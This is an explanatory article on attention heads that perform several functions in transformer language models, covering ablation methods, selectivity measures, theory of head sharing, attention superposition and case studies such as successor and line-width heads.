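# Attention heads with more than one function, and what they mean for removing a single capability

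## What an attention head computes and what it means to remove one

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Transformers contain attention heads, small units that move information from earlier places in a text to later ones. A model often has hundreds or thousands of them. Researchers tend to name a head after something they have seen it do, such as copying, retrieval or arithmetic. But the name covers only what somebody measured, and many heads do other things as well. Switching off the arithmetic heads to stop a model from doing arithmetic may therefore damage other abilities that nobody tested.

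A *function* of an attention head is an input-output behaviour of that one head that makes sense on its own, such as "attend to the previous newline and pass on the line width". A *capability* is something the whole model can do and a benchmark can measure, such as arithmetic or code generation, and it draws on many functions. A head's primary function is the one it is named after. Any other function is secondary, although it may matter more to the model's performance. A multi-purpose head, which researchers usually call polysemantic, has two or more unrelated functions.

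### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which starts the token's *residual stream*, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, the attention block first adds information from other positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately and adds the result. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the current position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token by rescaling them so that they are positive and sum to one.

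An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use because studying it takes little compute, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Textbooks describe the heads' results as stacked together and multiplied by one shared output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the products. We can therefore talk about one head's contribution to the block's output, and remove it.

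In this form, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, also adopt, a head's output at position *i* is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* at the head's input, and $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The product $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ is a score for how well position *j* matches the query from position *i*. The softmax converts these scores into $A_{ij}$, the fraction of the head's attention at *i* that goes to *j*. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information the head copies from *j* and how that information is represented when the head adds it to the stream at *i*. Researchers call the matching part the QK circuit (for query and key) and the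 copying part the OV circuit (for output and value).

The two circuits can be separated. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns frozen. With the $A_{ij}$ fixed, each head is a linear map from what it reads to what it writes. A head has only one attention pattern at a given position, but $W_{OV}$ can carry many directions at once, so one head could have more than one function.

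A head's attention shares must sum to one, so it always attends to something, even when it finds no match. In that case, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the first token and add almost nothing. A head that appears inactive on one dataset can therefore be active on another.

### How a head gets its label

Researchers usually pick a dataset, score every head on it, rank the heads and choose a cut-off. The score may come from the attention pattern, the head's effect on the logits, a probe or an ablation. Multiplying the head's output by the unembedding gives the amount the head adds directly to a given token's logit. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the head's activations. In an ablation, the experimenter disables the head and measures how much worse the model performs.

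Induction heads, the standard example, continue a sequence that has appeared before. If "Mr Dursley" occurs early in a text and the model has just read "Mr" again, an induction head raises the score of "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a model with two layers and no MLPs. In the first layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token with these records, so its QK circuit attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mr". Its OV circuit then copies that token into the prediction.

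The mechanism is harder to read from the weights in larger models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by behaviour alone. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, score heads on the attention part of this definition. They draw 50 random tokens, repeat them, and add up the attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its match in the first. They average this sum over 1,000 such sequences, normalise it to a score between 0 and 1, and label the top 2% of heads as induction heads.

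The cut-off is a convention and varies between papers. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used the top 1% and the top 3%, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) used the top 2% within each layer, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used the five highest-scoring heads in each model, whatever its size. In a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama 2 7B, the same label could apply to five heads or about thirty.

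Testing heads on random tokens rules out any help from knowledge of English, but it doesn't show what else the heads do on ordinary text. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass this test and do more elaborate things on other text. On a sentence given in English, French and German, one of them attends from each word to the place in the earlier version that corresponds to what comes next. It scored high for matching (0.85) and low for copying (0.20). Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These cases are hand-picked, and the evidence is attention patterns and logit effects, without ablation. They also don't prove that the heads have unrelated functions. Olsson and colleagues suggest that literal copying may be a special case of one looser rule,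 "find something similar and continue by analogy". But "induction head" in this usage means a head that passed the random-token test, which doesn't measure abilities such as translation.

Yin and Steinhardt found a case where researchers had relied on a head's label and misidentified what helps a model learn from examples in its prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose average output over several worked examples encodes the task, such as "give the antonym". To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. Across 12 models, the top 2% of heads on each measure barely overlapped, and in seven models the two groups had no head in common. But in most models the function-vector heads still ranked at around the 90th to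 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top induction heads made the models worse at learning from examples in the prompt. When Yin and Steinhardt spared any head that was also in the top function-vector group, the damage in models above a billion parameters shrank to about what ablating random heads would cause, which showed that a few heads with both properties had produced most of the effect.

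Researchers began naming heads in the language model BERT and in translation models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that researchers in 2019 found BERT heads that link verbs to their objects, and that others removed most of the heads in such models with little loss in performance. More recently, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports "general-purpose" heads in translation models that don't fit a single label, because they help with different relations between words and in different language pairs.

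### Ways of removing a head

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something that does not depend on the current input in the usual way. *Zero ablation* uses a vector of zeros. *Mean ablation* uses the head's average output over a dataset, which removes only the variation between inputs. *Resample ablation* uses the head's output on a different input. Zero ablation is the simplest and most common method, but the rest of the model may never have received a zero vector from that head during training, and some of the damage may come from how unusual that value is. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal operation, but their results depend on the dataset used.

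Even zeroing a head is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads together by then, so the code removed a little of every head. It should have zeroed the slice just before that matrix. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the wrong and right versions gave almost unrelated results for the 144 heads (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

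Huang's experiments also show that accuracy can be a misleading metric. GPT-2 small gets 0% of simple additions right, so no ablation can lower its score, and an unchanged score doesn't show that arithmetic survived. The log-probability of the correct answer still changes in such cases. It is measured in nats, and a loss of one nat means that the probability the model gives the correct answer fell by a factor of about 2.7.

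The measured effect of an ablation also depends on whether later layers can respond to it. The *direct effect* of a component is what it adds to the logits by itself, with everything downstream held fixed. The *total effect* also includes how later layers react to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions. This is surprising, because removing an important component should also disrupt whatever depends on it. But when they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution and made up for part of what was lost. They studied whole layers, but for heads too, a small total effect does not prove that the component was doing nothing.

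Several heads may also do the same work before any are removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that removing the five top-scoring induction heads reduced the models' gain from context by between 3.6% and 63.7%. The reduction was smallest in GPT-2-large, which has 720 heads in total.

### Removing a capability

*Capability-specific ablation* means choosing a set of heads for one capability and ablating them in order to remove that capability and nothing else. Loss on any other capability is *off-target damage*. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses a simple measure of success, which he calls selectivity:

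$$\text{selectivity} = \text{damage to the target} - \text{largest damage to any other capability tested}$$

Two invented sets of heads, with damage in percentage points, show how it works:

- Set A: arithmetic loses 40, translation 2, code 5. Selectivity is 40 − 5 = 35.
- Set B: arithmetic loses 40, translation 2, code 30. Selectivity is 40 − 30 = 10.

If nobody had tested code, both sets would have scored 38. Adding another test can lower a selectivity score but never raise it, so a high score may only mean that the tests missed a damaged capability. The units matter too, since a loss of ten points means something different for a model that started at 20% than for one that started at 90%. Damage can also be negative. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found that removing a few heads sometimes improves a model's score on a task. Using only the largest loss hides such gains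 whenever another capability gets worse.

Quirke searched three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads selective for arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates, clock times or factual recall. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the best five heads were cleanly selective. For clock-time problems in Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads worsened performance by 1.875 nats on the target task and by at most 0.486 on any other, a selectivity of 1.389. This showed that the task needs those heads, but not what they do. Quirke then moved the leading head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt, which made the answer to the addition problem more likely by 1.209 nats. But an activation from another subtraction prompt raised that same answer by 1.338 nats. The head was carrying general context from the prompt, and the test found nothing specific to addition.

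A selectivity score also needs a baseline. Huang ablated heads one at a time and selected the five whose removal hurt copying most. On fresh examples, removing one of these heads hurt copying by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly drawn heads, so the selected heads clearly mattered. But their removal hurt copying only 0.139 nats more than arithmetic on average. Random groups of five heads matched or exceeded that gap often enough to leave doubt about specificity (p = 0.078), and in a larger rerun the gap fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In the smaller DistilGPT2, the same comparison clearly favoured specificity.

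Capability-specific ablation assumes that if a head belongs to capability X, removing it will remove X and spare the rest. Removing the head may not remove X, because backup heads and other compensation can preserve it. Even when the head is correctly labeled, removing it can damage other capabilities in two ways.

Ablating a head to remove capability X can also damage capability Y for two reasons. The first is that the head may have another function. It may help with sums on one kind of input and do something unrelated on another, and the ablation removes both. The second is that X and Y may share a step. The previous-token head in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues could have a single function, and removing it would still disable every induction head, because they all depend on what it writes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*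 (2025) describes something similar in trained language models. The paper uses a probe to find heads that encode the hidden context behind a sequence of tokens, and counts those from which the probe could read the context with more than 85% accuracy. Zeroing these heads made the models' predictions worse and made the induction heads attend to the wrong places.

If a head has separate functions for X and Y, a finer intervention than removing the whole head might remove X and leave Y intact. No intervention can separate them at a step that both need. Benchmark scores after an ablation can look identical in these two cases, and the same drop in scores can have other causes, such as a zeroed output being unlike anything later layers normally receive.

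## How one head can carry out several functions

An attention head has only one attention pattern at a time, but it can carry out several functions because the pattern changes with the text, and the head's output can change with the pattern.

### One attention score, many matching rules

Researchers often describe the residual stream as a sum of *features*, which are directions that correspond to properties of the text, such as "this token is a verb". If $d_a$ is the direction of feature *a* and $f_a(i)$ is how strongly that feature is present at position *i*, then $x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a$. Before the softmax and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the attention score expands into a sum over pairs of features:

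$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, \left(d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b\right)$$

The term in brackets is a fixed number for each pair of features. If it is large and positive, feature *a* at the current token makes the head attend to earlier tokens with feature *b*. A pair adds to the score only when both features are present, so $W_{QK}$ works like a list of matching rules, most of which are inactive for any two tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) calculates these terms for individual heads in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5.

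An invented head with $d_h = 2$ shows how two rules can coexist. On a verb, it attends to the subject and passes on whether the subject is plural. Inside a quotation, it attends to the speaker's name and passes on whether the speaker is a woman. Its two matrices are

$$W_{QK} = 6\,(q_1 k_1^{\top} + q_2 k_2^{\top}), \qquad W_{OV} = o_1 v_1^{\top} + o_2 v_2^{\top}$$

All the vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The 6 already includes the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. For the first function, $q_1$ stands for "this is a verb", $k_1$ for "this is the subject", and $v_1$ for "this is plural", while $o_1$ is the direction in which the head writes that information. The vectors with subscript 2 play the same roles for the second function, which concerns the speaker.

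Suppose the head can attend to four tokens: a plural subject, a woman's name that identifies the speaker, and two irrelevant words. When the current token is a verb outside a quotation, the subject scores 6 and the other three tokens score 0. The subject's share of the attention is $e^6/(e^6+3)$, or about 0.993. The speaker's name gets almost none, because the rule for attending to it also requires $q_2$ at the current token.

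| Current token | Attention to subject | Attention to speaker's name | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb outside a quotation | 0.993 | 0.002 | $0.993\,o_1 + 0.002\,o_2$ |
| Another word inside a quotation | 0.002 | 0.993 | $0.002\,o_1 + 0.993\,o_2$ |
| Verb inside a quotation | 0.499 | 0.499 | $0.499\,o_1 + 0.499\,o_2$ |
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.250 | $0.250\,o_1 + 0.250\,o_2$ |

The functions interfere on a verb inside a quotation because both rules match. The attention must sum to one, so each function runs at half strength. When neither rule matches, the head spreads its attention evenly and still writes a weak, unneeded mixture. A trained head can avoid writing this mixture by attending to the first token and adding almost nothing, as induction heads do.

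Zeroing the head sets every output in the table to zero, which deletes both functions. An experimenter who found this head with a test of subject-verb agreement would probably call it an agreement head, and would have no reason to check whether the model could still identify the speaker. Deleting only the term $o_2 v_2^{\top}$ would remove the second function and keep the first, but the speaker's name would still receive half of the attention at verbs inside quotations, because that deletion doesn't change the matching rules.

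Competition between rules can also be useful. If we raise the strength of the first rule from 6 to 9, a verb inside a quotation gives the subject 0.952 of the attention and the speaker's name 0.047. The head now follows a priority rule, attending to the subject if there is one and otherwise to the speaker. Luger and colleagues want to know how often real heads do this, but they examined one pair of tokens at a time, which can't reveal logic that depends on competition between several earlier tokens.

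### How many directions a head can write to

The matrix $W_{OV}$ compresses a token's vector to $d_h$ numbers and then expands these to the width of the residual stream. Its rank is therefore at most $d_h$, so the head can write to at most $d_h$ mutually perpendicular directions. In GPT-2 small, that is 64 directions in a stream with 768 dimensions. The invented head has two such directions and uses one for each function.

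A head can handle more patterns than its rank if their directions can overlap. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head of rank *r* can attend to more than *r* subspaces when matching uses a sparse code, in which each pattern uses a few of the available directions. A third rule fits in the two-dimensional head if the three rules are placed at 120 degrees to each other. A match still scores 6, while a mismatch between rules now scores −3. The softmax turns negative scores into tiny shares, so the correct token still gets 0.995 of the attention if one of the irrelevant tokens carries the wrong key. Overlap causes more interference in writing than in matching. If the head also writes its three outputs at 120 degrees, a later component that reads the first output receives −0.5 whenever the head writes the second.

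A head can write in many output directions and still have only one function. An induction head, for example, needs many directions so that it can copy any token it finds. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a natural divide between attention features that write in one direction and features that copy large amounts of information. They grouped features that shared an attention pattern and found that group sizes varied smoothly, without two distinct populations. So there is no obvious rank that separates simple heads from multi-purpose ones.

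### When two functions need different attention at the same time

The invented head works well as long as its two functions are not needed on the same input. Theorists have shown that sharing a head requires far more resources when it must support two tasks on the same input and the tasks need different attention patterns. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, consider a head that reads a list of *n* whole numbers between 1 and *M*. One linear classifier must recover the smallest number from the head's output, and another must recover the largest.

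Either task is easy alone. For numbers up to 1,000, their construction gives a head 56 output dimensions, and two such heads support both tasks. For a single head that must support both, they prove that

$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\ge\; \min\left\{\left\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the vectors that the head averages, *p* is the number of binary places in their entries, and $\ell$ is the vectors' maximum length. The left side is roughly the number of bits needed to store one vector. This number grows with the square root of the range or with the length of the list, whichever is smaller. With two heads, the dimension only has to grow with the logarithm of the range.

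The proof relies on the head giving each number one fixed attention weight. If larger numbers get more weight, the smallest number in the list has little influence on the output, and its vector must be very distinctive for a classifier to find it. If larger numbers get less weight, the same problem affects the maximum. A mixed assignment doesn't help, because any long sequence of distinct weights contains a fairly long subsequence that only rises or only falls (the Erdős–Szekeres theorem). There is therefore always a large set of numbers for which one of the two tasks is difficult.

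For other problems, extra width doesn't help. Hsu and Xu describe a result by Viswanathan on exclusive-or, the function that is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. When one head reads the two bits, its outputs for 01 and 10 lie on the line between its outputs for 00 and 11, so no linear classifier can separate the two pairs. Two heads can solve the problem, with one acting as AND and the other as OR. For *n* bits, Hsu and Xu prove that the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial applied to their output must be at least *n*. Twelve bits therefore need at least twelve heads with a linear readout, or at least four with a cubic one.

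*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) discusses another problem that two narrow heads can solve and one head of unlimited width cannot. The input contains two items, a selector (1 or 2) that picks one of them, and a fixed final token where the selected item must appear. An attention score depends only on the current token and one earlier token. Because the final token is always the same, the scores of the two items can't change with the selector. Hsu and Xu note that the difficulty disappears if the answer can appear at the selector's position. A head can therefore switch functions only if the current token or the attended token already carries the trigger. If the trigger is elsewhere in the text, an earlier layer has to move it to one of those tokens first.

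These results apply to one attention layer with a restricted readout. Hsu and Xu acknowledge that one head followed by a neural network can approximate almost any function, given enough dimensions or precision. The results show that sharing a head between functions has a drawback, but they don't show that a language model would avoid it.

### Multi-purpose heads with and without superposition

Researchers knew about multi-purpose neurons before they studied multi-purpose heads. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron, and explains why this happens in small models. According to the paper, a network with more features than neurons stores the features in overlapping combinations, which is called superposition. Multi-purpose heads may arise in the same way, but the explanation for neurons does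 not establish this.

Luger and colleagues argue that an attention head can carry out several functions without superposition. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. If it responds both to plural subjects and to female speakers, later layers receive the same vector in either case, and only its strength can differ. They need other neurons to distinguish the two meanings, which makes this superposition by definition. In an invented example, a head writes $o_1$ for one function and $o_2$ for the other. A later component that measures the output along $o_1$ gets 0.993 when the first function runs alone and 0.002 when the second does, so it can distinguish them without any other head.

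A multi-purpose head can also be in superposition. Suppose head A writes $o_1$ for both functions, and head B writes $-o_1$ whenever the second function is active. The sum is correct, but A's output alone is ambiguous, so removing B would make it misleading even though A itself had not changed.

The argument shows that a head has the capacity for separate functions, but not that training uses this capacity or that later layers keep the outputs separate. Luger and colleagues found one head in Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated behaviours, but they haven't determined whether superposition is involved.

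### Toy models of attention superposition

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes an earlier attempt to build an example of heads in superposition, using a toy model that had to learn skip-trigrams. These rules predict a token from the current token and one somewhere before it. For example, "keep … in" suggests "mind", and "keep … at" suggests "bay". Once a head attends to "keep", what it copies depends only on "keep", so a head that raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" will sometimes raise the wrong one. Another head could correct this by lowering the wrong word's probability.

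*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a toy model in which a second head cancels the first head's output when the source token is the wrong one. The two heads divided the work so neatly that Anthropic's team regarded the result as closer to building a complex feature out of simple ones than to spreading one feature across heads. In July 2023, Anthropic published a simpler solution with only two heads, fewer than the team first thought the task needed. One head copies and the other does the opposite.

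*An OV-Coherent Toy Model* proposed a different reason superposition might arise. In its task, what a head should copy from one token depends on other tokens that it isn't attending to. A one-layer model with two heads and no MLP solved the task with perfect accuracy. The heads appeared to combine nested if-else rules, similar to the priority rule in the invented head, and to correct each other's outputs.

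Jermyn and colleagues then looked for the same effect in an 18-layer language model. They trained a network with 100,000 features to reproduce the output of an attention layer. Each feature could use its own weighted mix of the heads' attention patterns. When they tied each feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. A mix of heads is more flexible than one head, so some improvement was likely even without superposition.

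Luger and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this earlier one, are more cautious. They suspect that some attention features are spread across heads but know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They would count a behaviour as an example if it were hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several were viewed together. Without such a case, they write, it isn't clear that the toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads.

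### Transformers trained on factored processes

An attention head in a language model may be hard to interpret because it has several functions, because it is part of a larger circuit, or because a single head is the wrong unit to study. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (listed by the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference) separates these possibilities by training transformers on data for which the correct computation is known. The data come from several hidden processes, or factors, that run in parallel. To predict the next token, the model must update its estimate of each factor independently.

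In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small random processes at once and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 433. Nothing in the tokens reveals that there are five processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' hidden states would take 242 dimensions, whereas tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in a four-layer transformer's activations fell to about 10, whereas the combined representation would need 135. The model represented the five processes in perpendicular parts of the residual stream.

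One might expect each factor to get its own heads as well. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that this need not happen, and describes three regimes:

- **Specialised:** a head serves one factor.
- **Cooperating:** several heads together carry out the update for one factor.
- **Mixed:** a head contributes to several factors, so it is multi-purpose even though the factors have nothing to do with each other.

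All three can give correct predictions, because the task only constrains the sum of what the heads write for each factor. Suppose a factor needs a contribution of 0.3 from a certain earlier token. One head could supply all of it. Alternatively, one head could put 0.5 of its attention on that token and add the information, and another could put 0.2 there and subtract it. Neither head puts 0.3 of its attention on that token, and both can write something else for other factors.

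The study therefore introduces *effective subspace attention*, a single number that combines the heads' attention with what their OV circuits write into the part of the residual stream that belongs to one factor. In the simplified example, this number is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.3. It can match the theoretical prediction precisely even when the individual heads look uninterpretable.

The study reports that the regime depends on the number of heads, on training dynamics and on the spectrum of the process that generates the data. The spectrum is a set of numbers, called eigenvalues, that describe how quickly earlier tokens lose relevance. The research organisation Simplex (2025) explains in a progress report that attention can make the necessary updates by weighting earlier tokens by powers of an eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.7 gives weights of 0.7 one step back, 0.49 two steps back and 0.343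 three steps back.

In a separate post, Simplex predicted how many heads two factors would need, before running the experiment:

- With eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.7, one head is enough, because both factors need the same attention pattern.
- With 0.7 and 0.3, the factors need two heads, because the weights fall at different rates.
- With 0.7 and −0.3, they need three. The powers of −0.3 alternate in sign and attention can't be negative, so the second factor takes two heads of its own.
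- With 0.7 and −0.7, they need only two. The weights have the same size at every distance, so the factors can share a head at even distances, where the signs agree, and use another for the odd distances of the second factor.

In the first case, a single head would update two unrelated factors at every position without interference. Unlike the invented head, which had to switch between attention patterns, this head would use the same pattern for both functions, which differ only in what it copies and where it writes it. Zeroing the head would still damage both factors, and an experimenter who saw both predictions get worse could wrongly conclude that the factors shared a step.

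Other controlled studies find that heads specialise in stages during training. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports that all heads first concentrate on the positions that help prediction most. Later, one head branches off to learn a new pattern while the others compensate, and the heads gradually divide the patterns between them. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) derive a similar sequence mathematically, in which heads start unspecialised and then align with different signals over several stages. Heads in a trained model can still overlap in what they attend to. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined attention in a Sudoku-trained transformer over 6,400 puzzles and found many heads that concentrate on a particular box, or on a row or column of boxes.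 Some covered a whole band with extra weight on one box, and several heads sometimes covered the same region.

### From controlled models to language models

Experiments with controlled models can show that a transformer can learn a shared head, but not how many heads in a language model are shared, because the result depends on the data and number of heads the experimenter chose. The factors in these experiments are also unusually easy to separate. When Shai and colleagues added dependencies that made perfect separation impossible, their models still learned separate representations first, but then gradually used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

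Real text may contain few properties that are fully independent. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found that existing language models store several independently changing properties of a context in subspaces that overlap and share information. If a head's outputs overlap in the same way, a later component can't separate the head's functions as cleanly as in the invented head, and deleting one output direction would also remove part of another.

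Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this on real text in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that only a few matter for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination with little effect. The pieces in the attention layers had specific, interpretable roles, but they typically spanned several heads, including the pieces for attending to the previous token. This suggests that even in a small model trained on ordinary text, the boundaries between heads often don't match the boundaries between functions. The result doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard for superposition, though, because a piece can span several heads that each make sense alone.

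## Single heads studied on ordinary text

To find out what a head in a language model does, researchers run the model on ordinary text and look at every place where the head is active, including places unrelated to the function it is known for. An Anthropic researcher recalled in an online discussion that, in the company's early days, they had studied how models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. They soon had a partial explanation, but it failed on the full range of text, where all the components that had seemed to do arithmetic were also doing other things, often mainly other things. That investigation was casual, and its figures were not published. More careful studies of individual heads have since found that some do have several functions, while others have one broad function that researchers had described too narrowly.

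### A successor head that helps with acronyms

Successor heads raise the score of the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Gould and colleagues (2023) described these heads in *Successor Heads* and studied one on general text, L12H0 (head 0 in layer 12) of Pythia-1.4B, an openly available language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

They sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens each (65,536 tokens). They mean-ablated L12H0's direct effect on the logits and measured the change in loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token. They then classified what the head was doing in "winning" cases, where it helped the prediction more than any other head, and in "loss-reducing" cases, where it lowered the loss, whether or not another head helped more.

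| What L12H0 did | Share of winning cases | Share of loss reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Succession: raised the next item in a sequence | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Acronyms: raised the initials of earlier words | 23.8% | 10.8% |
| Greater-than: raised a number larger than an earlier one | 18.9% | 10.5% |
| Copying: raised a token that had already appeared | no separate share | 11.7% |
| Other | 14% | 28.7% |

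Succession is the largest named category on both measures, so the head's label is reasonable. But succession accounts for less than half of either total. Ablating L12H0 to stop the model from counting would also remove the head's contribution to acronyms.

The categories may not all be separate functions. Succession and greater-than both involve moving forward along an ordered sequence, and together they make up 48.7% of the loss reduction. Copying and acronyms both reuse something from earlier text. Merging each pair would still leave two functions with no obvious connection, and more than a quarter of the loss reduction is unclassified. The shares also cover only the head's direct effect.

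Tests on ordered sequences alone would have missed most of this. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team looked for successor heads in an 18-layer model, using lists of numbers, letters, days and months. They passed each item through each head's OV circuit and counted how often the next item in the list scored highest among all the listed items. The best head succeeded for about 80% of the items and the second-best for about 60%. They then mean-ablated heads while the model read sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". The three heads with the highest success rates ranked first, third and fifth by the damage their ablation caused.

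These results are good evidence that the heads increment, but the tests contained no prose in which an acronym could appear. The team left open whether the heads also help with incrementing years or with sentences such as "The next day, Tuesday". Even on the lists, the two best heads also tended to promote other items of the same category, such as any month after a month.

### One head, three attention patterns

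Head 1.4 (head 4 in layer 1) belongs to a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs, trained on web text and code. Researchers studying how this model completes docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions, noticed that the head acted as an induction head in one part of a prompt and attended to the last few tokens in another part. In 2023, they examined its behavior across the model's training data to see what else it did.

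They collected about 5 million attention rows from 5,000 prompts. Each row records how one token's attention is divided among the tokens before it. They labelled a row only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. The most common behaviour was attending to a few previous tokens. The next largest groups were inactive rows, where the head attends to the markers at the beginning or end of a text, and rows that fitted no label. For tokens made of a newline and three or seven spaces, about 87% of the rows had no label. Many of these probably showed another regular behaviour, attending from an indented line to an earlier line with a bigger indentation.

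An attention pattern may not affect the output, so the researchers also tested whether three of the behaviours did. For each one, they wrote prompts in which the behaviour should help predict an obvious next token. Then, at one position at a time, they forced the head to attend only to the beginning of the text.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first, before → after | Mean probability of correct token, before → after |
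|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Almost all of the damage came from changing the head's attention at the position where it showed the behaviour in question. Changing its attention at other positions in the induction prompts lowered the probability of the correct token by less than five percentage points. This links each loss to one behaviour, which zeroing the whole head would not have done.

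Because the researchers wrote the prompts to trigger each behaviour, the results don't show how much each behaviour contributes on ordinary text. They also made little progress in explaining how the head switches between behaviours. For both induction and bigger indentation, the decisive position was an indentation token, so both may be parts of one looser rule for matching lines of code. The previous-token behaviour, which mattered at an opening bracket, is harder to explain this way.

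### The line-width head

A language model that writes text with a fixed line length has to know when to start a new line. Earlier work at Anthropic had found heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that help by calculating line width. When Luger and colleagues viewed one of these heads on general text, they found three behaviours:

- **Newlines:** the head attends from a newline to a previous newline. It calculates the width of the line with help from heads in the layer before, which count characters.
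- **Years:** the model receives a year such as 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words:** the model receives some long words in pieces, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

Luger and colleagues found that these three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at, but they give no shares like those for the successor head. They also don't report ablating the head, so how much each behaviour matters to the model's predictions is unknown.

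From the tokens alone, the last two behaviours could be a single function, "attend to the start of whatever the tokeniser has split". Luger and colleagues therefore checked whether the head processes them differently. For the pairs of tokens that produced the head's largest outputs, they collected the query from the current token, the key from the attended token, and the output. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Years, split words and newlines formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors.

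Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, not proof. The directions with the most variation may have no effect on the attention score, and two functions may differ only along directions that PCA leaves out. They propose a stronger test but haven't carried it out. It would involve building three heads, one for each behaviour, and showing that together they reproduce the original head's output.

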